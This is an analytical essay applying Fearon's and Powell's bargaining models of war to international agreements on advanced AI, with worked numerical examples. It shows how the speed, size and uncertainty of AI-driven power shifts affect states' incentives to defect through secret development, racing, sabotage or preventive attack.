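# How the speed, size and uncertainty of AI-driven power shifts affect incentives to break agreements

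## Why states break agreements that both prefer

Under an agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), rival states would accept limits on what they build, such as a cap on the computing power used for one system, if the others do the same. The rivals in most of the literature are the United States and China. The systems at issue are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match very capable people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Two states may both prefer such an agreement to a race or a war and still fail to keep it, because one of them expects to be much stronger soon. Political scientists analyzed this problem for armies, territory and nuclear weapons before anyone applied the analysis to AI.

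### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the source of the framework, argued that war between rational states is a puzzle because it destroys things both sides value. Two states that know this could settle beforehand on something like the expected result and keep what the war would have destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show what keeps them from finding a deal or sticking to it. Pointing out that each side expects to gain from fighting, or that no world government exists to stop them, doesn't do this.

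A small example makes the point exact, with the notation that Powell (2006) uses in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Two states dispute a pie of size 1, which could stand for territory, markets or influence. If they fight, the first state wins the whole pie with probability p = 0.6, and the fighting destroys a share d = 0.2 of it, whoever wins. Call d the cost of conflict. On average, then, war gives the two states:

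- first state: p(1 − d) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- second state: (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

The first state does better than it would in war under any settlement that gives it more than 0.48, and the second under any that leaves it more than 0.32. Both therefore gain from any split that gives the first state between 0.48 and 0.68, which is the bargaining range. Its width is 0.20, the share that war would destroy, because the two war payoffs sum to 1 − d. A more destructive war widens the range, while a change in the odds of winning shifts the range without changing its width.

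Fearon needs three assumptions for this result: there is some true probability of victory, leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the states can divide the prize. The third looks doubtful for AI if the winner of a race would take everything. Powell replies that two states could award even an indivisible prize by a lottery with the same odds as the war. In the example, the lottery is worth 0.6 to one state and 0.4 to the other, compared with 0.48 and 0.32 from war. However, the loser of the lottery may refuse to honour the result. So a winner-take-all prize does not by itself rule out a deal that both sides prefer, but it is unclear who could enforce one.

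### The commitment problem

A commitment problem exists when a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can make it comply. This can happen even when both sides agree completely about the current and future odds. Bargains can also fail because each side has private information about its strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate, so the two disagree about what a fair deal would be.

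The problem usually comes from a power shift, a change in what each side could secure by force or other unilateral action. Suppose the first state's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. This makes it the rising state, although it was already ahead, and its rival the declining state. After the shift, war would be worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the rising state and 0.08 to the declining one, so the bargaining range for the rising state's share would run from 0.72 to 0.92. The old range stopped at 0.68, so any split that both would have signed before the shift would now give the rising state less than it could get by fighting, and it will demand new terms.

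The rising state's motive to renege thus comes after the shift, and it requires neither malice nor a change in the state's aims. In Fearon's model, the states understand each other's aims perfectly, but the stronger one no longer has a reason to accept the old terms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a version of this called the "power shift problem". A promise by the United States not to threaten other countries' survival would have to hold in a future where AI had freed the country from most outside constraints, and where a financial penalty that seems enormous today might be trivial.

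The declining state's motive to fight arises before the shift. In the example, it can expect 0.32 from fighting now, but only between 0.08 and 0.28 from any later settlement. The rising state can try to make up the difference by conceding more today, but Powell shows that for patient states no credible offer is enough once the shift is larger than what fighting would destroy. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not expect an attack. He illustrates this with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914. Russia could have promised not to use its growing army to press harder in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. Fearon claims only that this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

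The declining state would have no need to strike early if it could bind itself to fight later rather than give way, because its bargaining power would then not fall. But that threat is hard to believe, since giving way will be better for it than fighting when the time comes. The rising state could also, at least in principle, avoid provoking an attack by limiting the source of its new strength. A restraint agreement on AI is one such limit, but it works only as long as the rising state cannot secretly resume building.

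Writers on AI attribute the declining state's motive to China. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. A government that expected this would see little value in any later settlement. It could expect this whether or not superintelligence would have that effect.

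### Four forms of defection

Defection means abandoning restraint or refusing to adopt it. In competition over AI, a state can defect by developing AI secretly, racing openly, sabotaging a rival or launching a preventive attack.

A state that secretly breaks an agreement on AI development loses little at first, because its rival keeps to the agreement until someone finds out. Its secret work can settle the contest only if its lead becomes decisive before the rival catches up. How quickly the rival can catch up depends partly on how the agreement is enforced. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips with built-in controls, compares agreements that rely on verification with agreements in which the chips enforce a set of rules. A state can leave a verification agreement suddenly, but its rival can respond just as fast. Where the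 chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to get around them may gain a longer head start, because its rival must still work out how to do the same on its own chips.

If a state races openly, its rival immediately stops holding back, and both then face the dangers of moving fast. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. They also argue that states prefer mutual restraint to racing, and race only if they believe that others will. A race ends the contest if one state gains a lead that its rivals cannot undo. Otherwise the same rivals face each other again with stronger systems.

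Sabotage, such as a cyberattack on a rival's project, involves smaller losses than open war, but it mostly just delays the rival, which can repair the damage and guard against a repeat. The delay may be short. *Against Racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that some states may be unable to carry out such operations, or to do enough damage with them. Such a state may see escalation as its only remaining means of survival.

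A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Against an AI programme, it could mean strikes on data centres or chip factories. Between nuclear powers, it is potentially by far the most damaging form of defection. Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might still gamble that a limited strike would stay limited. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over seemingly harmless activity by a nuclear-armed rival, but they allow that either might risk war if the other were plainly about to pull far ahead.

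Such a strike also differs from war in Fearon's model, where the winner imposes its preferred outcome in every later period. A country that loses its data centres can build new ones, so the attacker may gain only a delay. It should weigh the cost of war against the value of that delay, not against a permanent 0.32. This makes preventive attack less attractive than the simple model implies, unless the attacker can strike repeatedly or use the delay to take the lead itself.

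### Speed, size, durability and uncertainty

People often argue that fast or winner-take-all AI makes AI agreements unworkable, and that gradual progress keeps them workable. Whether either claim is right depends on four properties of the power shift.

The speed of an AI-driven power shift depends partly on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would give states time to adapt, as Rendall and colleagues note, while AI that improved its own successors could bring superintelligence much sooner. Katzke and Futerman argue that if capabilities rise gradually, rivals can run their own projects and stay roughly level, so only a very rapid leap could give one state a decisive military advantage. But slow progress may also be dangerous. Sarah Kreps, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence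 Race and International Security* (2025), sees much of the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate.

The size of the shift matters because a modest advantage may leave a rival secure. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as enough military superiority to effectively take over the world, while Patell and Guest also require that the holder can sustain its position indefinitely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from a lesser dominance that would leave nuclear deterrence intact. It is an open question whether a strategic monopoly is possible. Its holder would have to limit the harm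 from nuclear retaliation to a level it could tolerate, and Fearon argues in another chapter of the Perry World House collection that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability.

Even a large lead may be brief if rivals copy or steal the technology, and a declining state that expects to catch up has less reason to fight. Patell and Guest infer that a promise of restraint needs to hold only until the strategic situation changes. But a state with a short lead can still do permanent harm if it uses the lead for lock-in, which means turning a present advantage into an outcome that rivals cannot reverse.

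States can be uncertain about who will lead in AI, by how much and for how long. AI is hard to assess from outside because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, it can't be counted like planes or missiles. This uncertainty could make agreements either more or less likely to break. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, reports an argument by Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro that large, rapid power shifts nearly always come from a decision to build weapons, which take time to arrive. If rivals can see the whole build-up, they can deter it by threatening to strike before the weapons are ready. On this argument, preventive war requires doubt about what the other side is building. But Patell and Guest argue that a rival needs less reassurance to stay out of a war if it is unsure whether decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it.

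### The available evidence

No state has yet experienced a power shift caused by AGI or superintelligence, so all the evidence on these questions is indirect. Formal models show which combinations of motives and odds can defeat a bargain, but they cannot be used to predict which crisis will end in war. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and likens explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Takeoff models have a different weakness, because small changes in their assumptions about research and computing power can greatly change the dates and growth rates they produce.

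Measurements of AI progress record how systems perform on tests, which don't directly measure military or economic power. Historical cases involve real governments with real stakes, but they are few and concern technologies that spread more slowly than software. Wargames and surveys can test how officials, experts or the public respond to the AI scenario itself, though participants face no consequences for a wrong answer. The diplomacy of 2025 and 2026 is closest to the behaviour in question. However, governments and companies have strategic reasons for what they announce, and an offer of restraint made before a power shift is weak evidence of what they will do after it.

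## How large a sudden shift must be to break a bargain

A rising state can try to keep the peace by conceding more today, but if the coming shift in power is too large, it cannot concede enough. In *The Inefficient Use of Power*, Powell (2004) derived a general condition for when this happens, which covers coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. Powell (2006) used that condition to work out how far the odds of winning a war must move in one step before no deal between two states can hold.

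### The most a rising state can offer

Suppose the two states divide a new pie in every period instead of dividing one pie once. The winner of a war takes every pie from then on, but the fighting permanently destroys a share d of each. The discount factor δ is the weight a state gives to next period's pie relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, all present and future pies together are worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10 times today's pie.

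In the earlier example, the rising state's chance of winning, p, jumps from 0.6 to 0.9, so the shift Δ is 0.3, and d is 0.2. The declining state compares two totals:

- If it fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) = 0.32 per period, which is worth 3.2 in all.
- If it waits, the rising state can give it the whole of today's pie, worth 1. From the next period on, it could secure (p + Δ)(1 − d) = 0.72 by force, which leaves the declining state at most 0.28 per period, worth 2.52 today. The best credible offer is therefore 3.52.

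A deal is possible here, but only just. With δ = 0.95, fighting is worth 6.4 and the best credible offer 6.32, so the declining state fights. In general, no deal holds if

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ).

Powell rearranges this to show that a bargain must fail when the per-period shift in power exceeds the bargaining surplus. The shift is how much more the rising state could secure by fighting next period than by fighting now. The surplus is what remains of all the pies after subtracting what each state could secure by fighting now. In the example with δ = 0.95, the shift is 4.08 and the surplus is 4, so the bargain fails.

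When power is shifting, patience makes a bargain harder to sustain, because a patient declining state cares less about a one-off concession today and more about the poor terms it will face afterwards. Patience usually has the opposite effect. When the same states face each other on the same terms forever, patient ones can always sustain an efficient agreement, because each fears losing future cooperation. Powell points out that his condition for breakdown can never hold in that setting.

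Speed matters for a similar reason. A state that discounts the future by 5 percent a year has a discount factor δ of 0.95 if the shift takes a year, but more than 0.99 if it takes a month. The faster the shift, the less the rising state can hand over beforehand. If the shift takes years, the two sides may renegotiate along the way, which the one-step calculation ignores.

### The shift needed at each cost of conflict

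For very patient states, today's gift hardly counts, and the comparison is between what the declining state gets per period from fighting now and what it gets per period after the shift:

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

p cancels out, leaving Δ(1 − d) > d, so the shift must be larger than d/(1 − d). Since no state's chance of winning can exceed 1, the rising state's chance must also start low enough to increase by that much.

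| Share destroyed by fighting (d) | Shift needed to break the bargain | Highest starting odds that leave room for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | about 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | about 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | about 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.40 | about 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 or more | none large enough | none |

If the states start with even odds of winning, the rising state can gain at most 0.5, so a war that destroys more than a third of the pie rules out a breakdown of this kind. The strongest result in the table, that no shift can break a bargain when war would destroy half the pie, depends on how one counts the costs of war. In his 2004 paper, Powell subtracts a fixed cost from each state's payoff, whether it wins or loses, and the shift then only has to exceed the two costs combined. If those add up to half the pie, a shift of slightly more than 0.5 is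 enough to break the bargain.

The starting balance also matters if states are not perfectly patient. Schub argues in *Unfair Fights* that larger initial asymmetries reduce the shift needed to undermine bargaining, and reports statistical tests that support this. Powell's formula gives the same result when the declining state starts out stronger. With d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, a rising state that begins with a 10 percent chance of winning breaks the bargain by gaining about 29 percentage points, while one that begins at 60 percent must gain about 34. An AI leader that pulls further ahead is like the state that begins at 60 percent, so its existing lead slightly increases the shift needed to break the bargain.

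These are large shifts for a single period. Powell suggested that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause war in this way, although he thought it very hard to choose realistic values for such a simple model. He also left the source of the shift unexplained. People who worry about AI are in effect proposing a source that could be big and fast enough, but a jump in what AI systems can do would not necessarily raise a state's chance of winning a war by 0.25.

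Patient states cannot keep a bargain when the shift exceeds the threshold, but bargains can also fail for other reasons when the shift is smaller.

### Cheaper ways to defect

Most ways of breaking an AI agreement would be far less destructive than a war. Kenkel and Schram (2023) criticise simple bargaining models for offering states only war or peace, when real states can also impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks or drone strikes, or support an adversary's enemies. Let d be the share of the pie destroyed by the action a state takes. An operation with d = 0.02 is worthwhile once the expected shift exceeds about 0.02, but a war with d = 0.20 is worthwhile only if the shift is twelve times as large. An agreement could therefore be quite safe from preventive attack and still be vulnerable to secret development or sabotage.

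However, the threshold applies only to actions that settle the matter permanently, and sabotage mostly just delays the rival. To adjust for this roughly, suppose a period is a year. In the running example, the shift will worsen the declining state's terms by Δ(1 − d) = 0.24 of a pie per period, so each month of delay saves it 0.02. If an act of sabotage loses the state 0.02, it is worthwhile only if it sets the rival back by more than a month, and the state must bear that loss again for the next delay. Retaliation, which this estimate leaves out, would increase the loss. The low threshold therefore overstates how tempting sabotage is when the rival can recover quickly.

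Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 of which ended without total military victory for either side. They object that Powell's account explains how a war starts but not how it could end in a settlement, since the commitment problem would remain.

Coercion short of war can also change the risk of war, though models differ on whether it raises or lowers that risk. Political scientists use "hassling" for limited conflict that slows a rival's rise without defeating it. In *When Deterrence Fails*, Schram models a state that can accept a rival's rise, hassle the rival or go to war, and that knows its own hassling capability better than the rival does. The rival therefore can't tell how fast it can grow without provoking a response, and Schram finds that better hassling capabilities can lead to worse outcomes. *Hassling as Money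 Burning* makes nearly the opposite case. If the hassling would continue even after a major war, it reduces what the victor would gain and so weakens the declining state's reason to start one. On that view, two AI powers might tolerate a steady level of cyberattacks on each other's projects because the attacks make a larger war less attractive.

### When later coercion costs less than war now

The table uses the same d for war today and coercion tomorrow. Under that assumption, a state that is certain to lose later still has some protection, because its rival would have to destroy much of the prize to take it. AI might remove that protection if it made coercion much less destructive, for instance by helping the rival find and destroy the state's missile submarines, a worry that Rendall and colleagues mention. The effect on the bargain is easy to calculate, whether or not AI could do this.

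Suppose a war today would have even odds and destroy 60 percent of the pie, and the declining state is certain to lose tomorrow. Fighting now gives the declining state an expected 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 per period. If coercion tomorrow would also destroy 60 percent, the rising state could secure only 0.4 by force, so the declining state could keep 0.6 by submitting. But if AI reduces the destruction from coercion to 10 percent, the rising state could secure 0.9, and submitting leaves the declining state 0.1. Fighting now is then the better choice, even though war today is as destructive as before.

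This is arithmetic within the model and doesn't show how likely such a change is. Powell's 2006 calculation holds the cost constant, but his general condition allows it to change because it compares only what each state can secure at each point.

A state that is certain to lose can keep at most as much as coercing it would destroy. In the example, it therefore prefers to fight now if later coercion would destroy less than 20 percent. That threshold falls as war becomes more destructive. If war now would destroy 95 percent, which is closer to what people fear from a nuclear exchange, fighting is worth 0.025, so the state prefers it only if later coercion would destroy less than 2.5 percent. Nuclear weapons thus still restrain a declining state, as long as it doesn't expect them to become nearly useless.

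A low coercion cost isn't enough to break a bargain unless the odds of winning also shift. If both states still had an even chance tomorrow, a coercion cost of 10 percent would leave the declining state up to 0.55, compared with 0.2 from fighting. The rising state's chance of winning would have to reach about 0.89 before the declining state did better by fighting. The bargain is therefore in danger when an AI lead makes the rising state likely to win at low cost.

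With the same numbers, the rising state could prevent a war by guaranteeing its rival slightly more than 0.2 per period, instead of the 0.1 the rival would otherwise expect. It would not need to promise an equal share. Patell and Guest similarly suggest, without the arithmetic, that measures of restraint could keep adversaries from becoming concerned enough to start a preventive war. But the rising state must be unable to withdraw the guarantee after the shift, and in the model it has no way to make such a guarantee.

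### First strikes and concessions as sudden shifts

Striking first can also shift power. Suppose two states have even odds of winning a war, but attacking first raises a state's chance by f = 0.15. If war destroys a fifth of the pie, each state can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the original pie from striking first, and no division can give both of them that much.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage creates the same problem. A state that keeps negotiating when it could attack gives its rival the chance to strike first, which lowers its own odds of winning from 0.65 to 0.35. The shift is 2f, and for patient states the bargain fails if 2f(1 − d) > d, which is the earlier condition with 2f in place of Δ. At d = 0.2, it fails if f is more than 0.125. Neither state has to be rising over time, and both have a motive to attack immediately. An even split would give each state 0.5, compared with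 0.4 from a war in which either is equally likely to strike first, but neither can trust the other to keep to the split.

For AI, the danger would be a capability that is much more effective if used first, such as a cyberattack that disables a rival's defences. Leventoğlu and Slantchev doubt that surprise usually matters so much. They note that the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 both achieved surprise without deciding the war. In their model, war is a series of destructive battles, and surprise helps only in the current one. Peace can therefore survive a large, rapid shift if each state can credibly threaten to answer a surprise attack with a long and destructive fight.

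Such threats are hard to believe, because once fighting starts both sides want to settle quickly. In the model, fighting eventually solves the problem by using up resources, leaving less for a surprise attacker to seize. Similarly, an AI agreement is safer if the victim of a sudden breakout could still inflict heavy losses afterwards and would choose to do so.

A concession can also cause a sudden shift when what is conceded is itself a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced AI chips might be a modern equivalent, since a state that receives them in a settlement could use them to demand more. How big the jump must be to cause a fight depends on who has the bargaining power. If the state making the concession sets the terms, it keeps the surplus from avoiding war, so it has more to lose by fighting, and only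 a jump larger than d/(1 − d) is certain to cause a fight. If the state demanding the concession sets the terms, the conceding state doesn't get that surplus, and even a small jump can cause a fight when both states are patient.

### What the two simplifying assumptions hide

The calculations treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell also considers a state whose ruling faction worries about staying in office. Suppose the faction must give the opposition a tenth of whatever the state has, and would itself get only a tenth if it lost power. It has a 40 percent chance of staying in power if it accepts a settlement, but a 90 percent chance if it fights and wins. If the state's probability of victory is 0.6 and d is 0.2, the faction expects about 0.39 from war. A settlement worth x to the state is worth only 0.42x to the faction, so the faction would insist on about 0.94 of the pie.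 The rival would concede at most 0.68, so the states go to war. They do so even though the balance of power between them hasn't shifted, because peace would shift power between the factions at home. Leaders who had promised the public a victory in an AI race could face the same choice.

Powell also assumes that both states know the odds, how much war would destroy and the coming shift. In practice, states keep secrets, so they can disagree about the odds. Fearon describes such a disagreement before the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. If we read "almost certain" as 0.9 and set d at 0.2, Japan expected 0.4 from war and Russia expected 0.72. These add up to 1.12, more than the whole pie, so no settlement could have satisfied both, even without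 any shift in power. Rivals that keep their best AI systems secret could disagree about the odds in the same way.

Better information would correct errors like these, but it can't remove a commitment problem. Powell argues that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If inspectors showed that a rival was about to gain more than the threshold in the table, they would confirm the declining state's reason to attack.

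The costs in the table also leave out what states spend on deterring each other. Powell shows that at least one of two patient states will prefer war if their combined military spending takes a larger share of the pie each period than war would destroy. If each had to spend 6 percent indefinitely to keep up in AI, for a total of 12 percent, then even without a power shift, one of them would prefer a war that destroyed 10 percent and ended the rivalry. Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953, writing to his secretary of state that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

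## Whether gradual change lets rivals renegotiate step by step

Two states whose agreement would not survive a large, sudden shift in power might keep it if the same shift came in many small steps, because they could revise the terms as the odds of winning a conflict changed. This is the main reason to think that gradual AI progress keeps agreements workable. Several formal models support the idea, but they differ on whether the rising state grows stronger by itself or only through its rival's concessions, which matters a great deal for AI.

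### Small concessions for small shifts

In his 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power*, Powell models a declining state whose rival becomes a little more likely to win a war in each period. As long as each step is small compared with what war would destroy, the declining state prefers to concede just enough to keep its rival from attacking. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning climbs steadily from 0.6 to 0.9 over ten years, and war would destroy a fifth of the value in dispute. Each year, the amount the rising state could expect to win by force grows by 2.4% of that value, and the declining state can raise its concessions by roughly as much. If both states were very patient, the same rise in a single step would break the bargain.

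A declining state must care where its concessions will end, even though renegotiating step by step seems to need little trust because each side has to honour only the current terms. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) considers a declining state that is unsure of its rival's aims, as Britain was in the 1930s. It does better to appease a rival with limited aims but to fight one with unlimited aims, and to fight early because it is getting weaker. A gradual rise gives the declining state time to learn which kind of rival it faces, though it loses strength while it waits.

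### Bargaining over the sources of power

One might expect a state to fight rather than cede anything that strengthens its rival, such as a strategic province or a large stock of AI chips.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, showed that this need not happen. In his model, two states divide territory, and the share each holds in one period determines its odds of winning a war in the next. In every period, the first state announces a new division, and the second accepts it or fights. War never occurs if three things are true:

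- the states can divide the territory as finely as they like
- neither enjoys gambling
- a small change in territory produces only a small change in the odds.

The first state can then always make a demand small enough that its rival would rather concede than fight. It prefers this to starting a war because it gains what the war would have destroyed.

If a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, the first state demands an extra c(1 − δ)² of the territory in each period, where c is the second state's one-off cost of war and δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9 and a war that costs the second state twice what the whole territory is worth in one period, each demand is for 2% of the territory. If territory had no effect on power, the first state would demand 20% immediately. The second state resists large concessions because it fears future demands, but it can't credibly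 threaten war over a small enough one.

Peace in this model can be very bad for one side. If each state starts with half the territory, the second state in the example has nothing left after 25 rounds, even without a war. Whether the concessions go that far depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning. An initially stronger state tends to absorb the weaker one when a small advantage in resources greatly improves the odds, which Fearon calls offence dominance, but the states tend to settle into a rough balance when it improves them only a little. AI would resemble the offence-dominant case if slightly more computing power let a state improve its AI much faster.

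A government that foresaw this might fight anyway. Fearon mentions Finland and Poland in 1939 as small states that fought wars they could be expected to lose. He suggests that such states may hope for outside help, want to protect a reputation, or have leaders whose interests differ from their citizens'.

### Jumps in power

The peaceful result fails if a small concession causes a jump in power. In Fearon's example, a river protects two states from each other, and a state that gains a foothold on the far bank may suddenly be able to conquer the rest of its rival's territory. The state demanding the foothold would like to promise not to exploit it, but can't make that promise binding. If that state is also dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than live with the present division forever, war can follow.

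In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in one state's chance of winning can cause fighting if the states are patient enough. Powell objects that this result depends on treating war as a one-off loss, which becomes trivial when weighed against an endless future. If war instead destroys a fixed share d of the benefits the states divide in every future period, he finds that only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause fighting. With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.25, so a concession that raised the demanding state's chance of winning from 0.35 to 0.55 would fall short, while one that raised it to 0.65 would exceed it.

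However, changing the cost of war does not fully answer Fearon's argument. He also considers concessions that come only in fixed units, so that even the smallest one causes a jump in power. He notes that patient states may still fight over such concessions when war does permanent damage. Powell's threshold also holds only if the conceding state sets the terms, but in Fearon's model the demanding state sets them.

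For AI, the size of the jump in power depends partly on what a state hands over. Chips are easy to divide, since a government can license 10,000 this quarter and decide about the next 10,000 later. But if a rival needed a certain number in one place to train a much stronger model, the chips' military value could jump once it had that many. Computing power rented over the internet is easier to control, because the owner can change the amount from day to day or cut it off.

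Access to a model can work the same way if the owner keeps the model on its own machines. If the owner instead hands over the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the recipient can copy them and the owner can't take them back. Two states that want to proceed in small steps should therefore prefer rented computing power and supervised model access over transfers of weights, even when the immediate benefit to the recipient is the same.

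### Giving up future strength

These models don't explain why a rising state would not simply agree to rise less. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) models states that can trade the sources of military strength separately from the benefits they are fighting over. War never occurs in this model, however large or fast the expected shift, because the rising state can give up enough of its future strength now to make its promise to keep the agreement credible. For example, the eighteenth-century French minister Choiseul limited France's rebuilt navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack.

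Under an AI agreement, a leading state could similarly destroy chips, export them or put them under joint control, but it can't give up knowledge in this way. Chadefaux thinks intangible strengths are a smaller obstacle than they appear, because they mostly make material resources more effective. On that reasoning, a state with better algorithms could offset its advantage by keeping fewer chips. This would become difficult if its software improved so quickly that a small, easily hidden stock of chips could do what once took a large data centre.

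A second difficulty is that resources often create wealth as well as power. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours, and a government might be just as reluctant to give up computing power that its companies depend on. He finds that when the same resource provides both wealth and power, war can occur even without a jump in power if the two states value the future differently. The danger is greatest when the declining state is patient and the rising state is impatient, because the declining state wants a large concession now to protect its future position and the rising state cares too much about the present to make one.

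Chadefaux expects autocracies to be more patient than democracies, so he suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy would be the most dangerous pairing. A United States pulling ahead of China in AI would fit that description. But nobody can observe a government's discount factor directly, and he warns against reading much into this match.

### Looking at the whole path

An AI lead may also grow through a state's own research, whatever its rival concedes. The rising state then can't make the shift in power smaller by demanding less. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, argues that the declining state should consider all the shifts it expects in the future. A series of small shifts can break a bargain even if each would be harmless alone.

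His reasoning starts from the rising state's option to wait. It can always stay at peace for T years and then fight, when its chance of winning will be p_T. Whatever the two states agree today must be worth at least as much to it as the best of these plans, and the declining state can have at most what remains. No deal holds if, for some T,

δ^T × p_T > p + d/(1 − d),

where p is the rising state's present chance of winning. The left side is its future chance of winning, discounted to today. With T = 1, this is the one-period condition.

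As an illustration, take a starting chance of one third, a discount factor of 0.96 a year and d = 0.2. The right side is then about 0.583, and the condition gives different answers for three possible shifts:

- If the rising state's chance increases to 0.62 in one year, its discounted value is 0.595, so the bargain breaks.
- If the same increase takes ten years, the discounted value is only 0.41, and a peaceful deal remains possible.
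- If the chance grows by slightly more than 9 percent a year for twelve years, it reaches about 0.96, with a discounted value of 0.587. The bargain breaks again.

In the third case, the rising state never gains more than about eight percentage points in a year, which is far too little to break the bargain by itself. Yet the declining state should attack at the start of the rise, when its odds are best.

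Slowness still helps, because under these parameters even a steady rise to certain victory fails to meet the condition if it takes longer than about 13 years (0.96 to the 13th power is 0.588, and one more year brings it below 0.583). This limit depends heavily on the other numbers. If war would destroy only a tenth of the pie, certain victory almost 20 years away would be enough to break the bargain, but if war would destroy three tenths, victory would have to be less than seven years away. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces the original 13 years to about five, while 0.99 extends them to more than 50.

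Krainin's condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. It assumes the declining state gets the best possible deal, in which the rising state takes nothing for T years and afterwards only what it could get by fighting. If even that deal is worse than war for the declining state, no other can work, but a less generous deal may fail much sooner. The condition can also be false today and become true later. With the same numbers, the rising state's leap to certain victory gives the declining state no reason to fight when it is 20 years away, but does once it is 13 years away.

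### Who sets the terms

How generous the deal will be depends on who makes the offers. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell assumes that the side gaining strength makes them. In every period, it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that gives its rival no more than the rival would get from war. It always wants to offer enough to avoid war, because it keeps everything that fighting would have destroyed. But it can't offer more than all there is to divide in that period, which may not be enough.

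Applying this rule to the ten-year rise from one third to 0.62 reverses the result. At the start, fighting is worth 13.33 pies to the declining state. A year later, after its chance of winning has fallen by 2.9 percentage points, fighting will be worth 12.76 pies, or 12.25 discounted to today. The rising state would therefore have to give the declining state 1.08 pies this year to make waiting worthwhile, but only one pie is available.

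The table extends the calculation to shifts of other lengths. For each length, it shows how high the rising state's chance of winning must climb, at a steady rate from one third, before the bargain breaks.

| Length of the shift | If the declining state sets the terms | If the rising state sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 3 years | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 5 years | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 10 years | 0.88 | 0.58 |
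| 13 years | 0.99 | 0.65 |

A rise to 0.62 can be peaceful in as little as two years if the declining state sets the terms, but it needs about twelve if the rising state does. Real negotiations would probably fall in between, though a state with a growing lead in AI might well be able to dictate terms, which would put it closer to the right-hand column. Its bargaining strength could then make war more likely, because its rival would expect to gain nothing from any future deal.

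The rising state could reduce the problem if it had more to give at the outset. Powell compares this limit on what it can give to a shortage of cash, and suggests that borrowing or foreign aid could help a state that can't pay enough from current income. A leading AI state might transfer lasting assets, such as chip factories or a stake in its AI companies, as long as it couldn't take them back later. An economic downturn would worsen the problem because there would be less to offer.

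Powell also notes that a state can often limit the damage from a setback by spending more on its armed forces. A government falling behind in AI could likewise move money into computing power and research. If this slowed its relative decline, the shift in power would take longer and the final gap would be smaller, so the bargain would be safer.

### How often states can renegotiate

In these calculations, bargaining more often barely helps the two states keep the peace. If they bargain every month instead of every year, power shifts about a twelfth as much between rounds, but the benefits they can divide in each round shrink by the same proportion. When the rising state sets the terms, the fastest steady shift that keeps the peace is about 2.4 percentage points a year in either case. That limit depends on how much the rising state can concede before its power has grown, which depends on how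 much time passes.

Frequent meetings help when the agreement itself controls the source of power. If some measure of AI capability doubled every six months, it would quadruple between yearly reviews and grow about a thousandfold between reviews five years apart. A limit on chips that looked safe when both sides signed it could allow a dangerous system well before the next meeting. Between monthly reviews, capability would grow by only about 12 percent, so the two sides could adjust the limit in much smaller steps. Even then, a steady increase in capability could produce a sudden increase in power.

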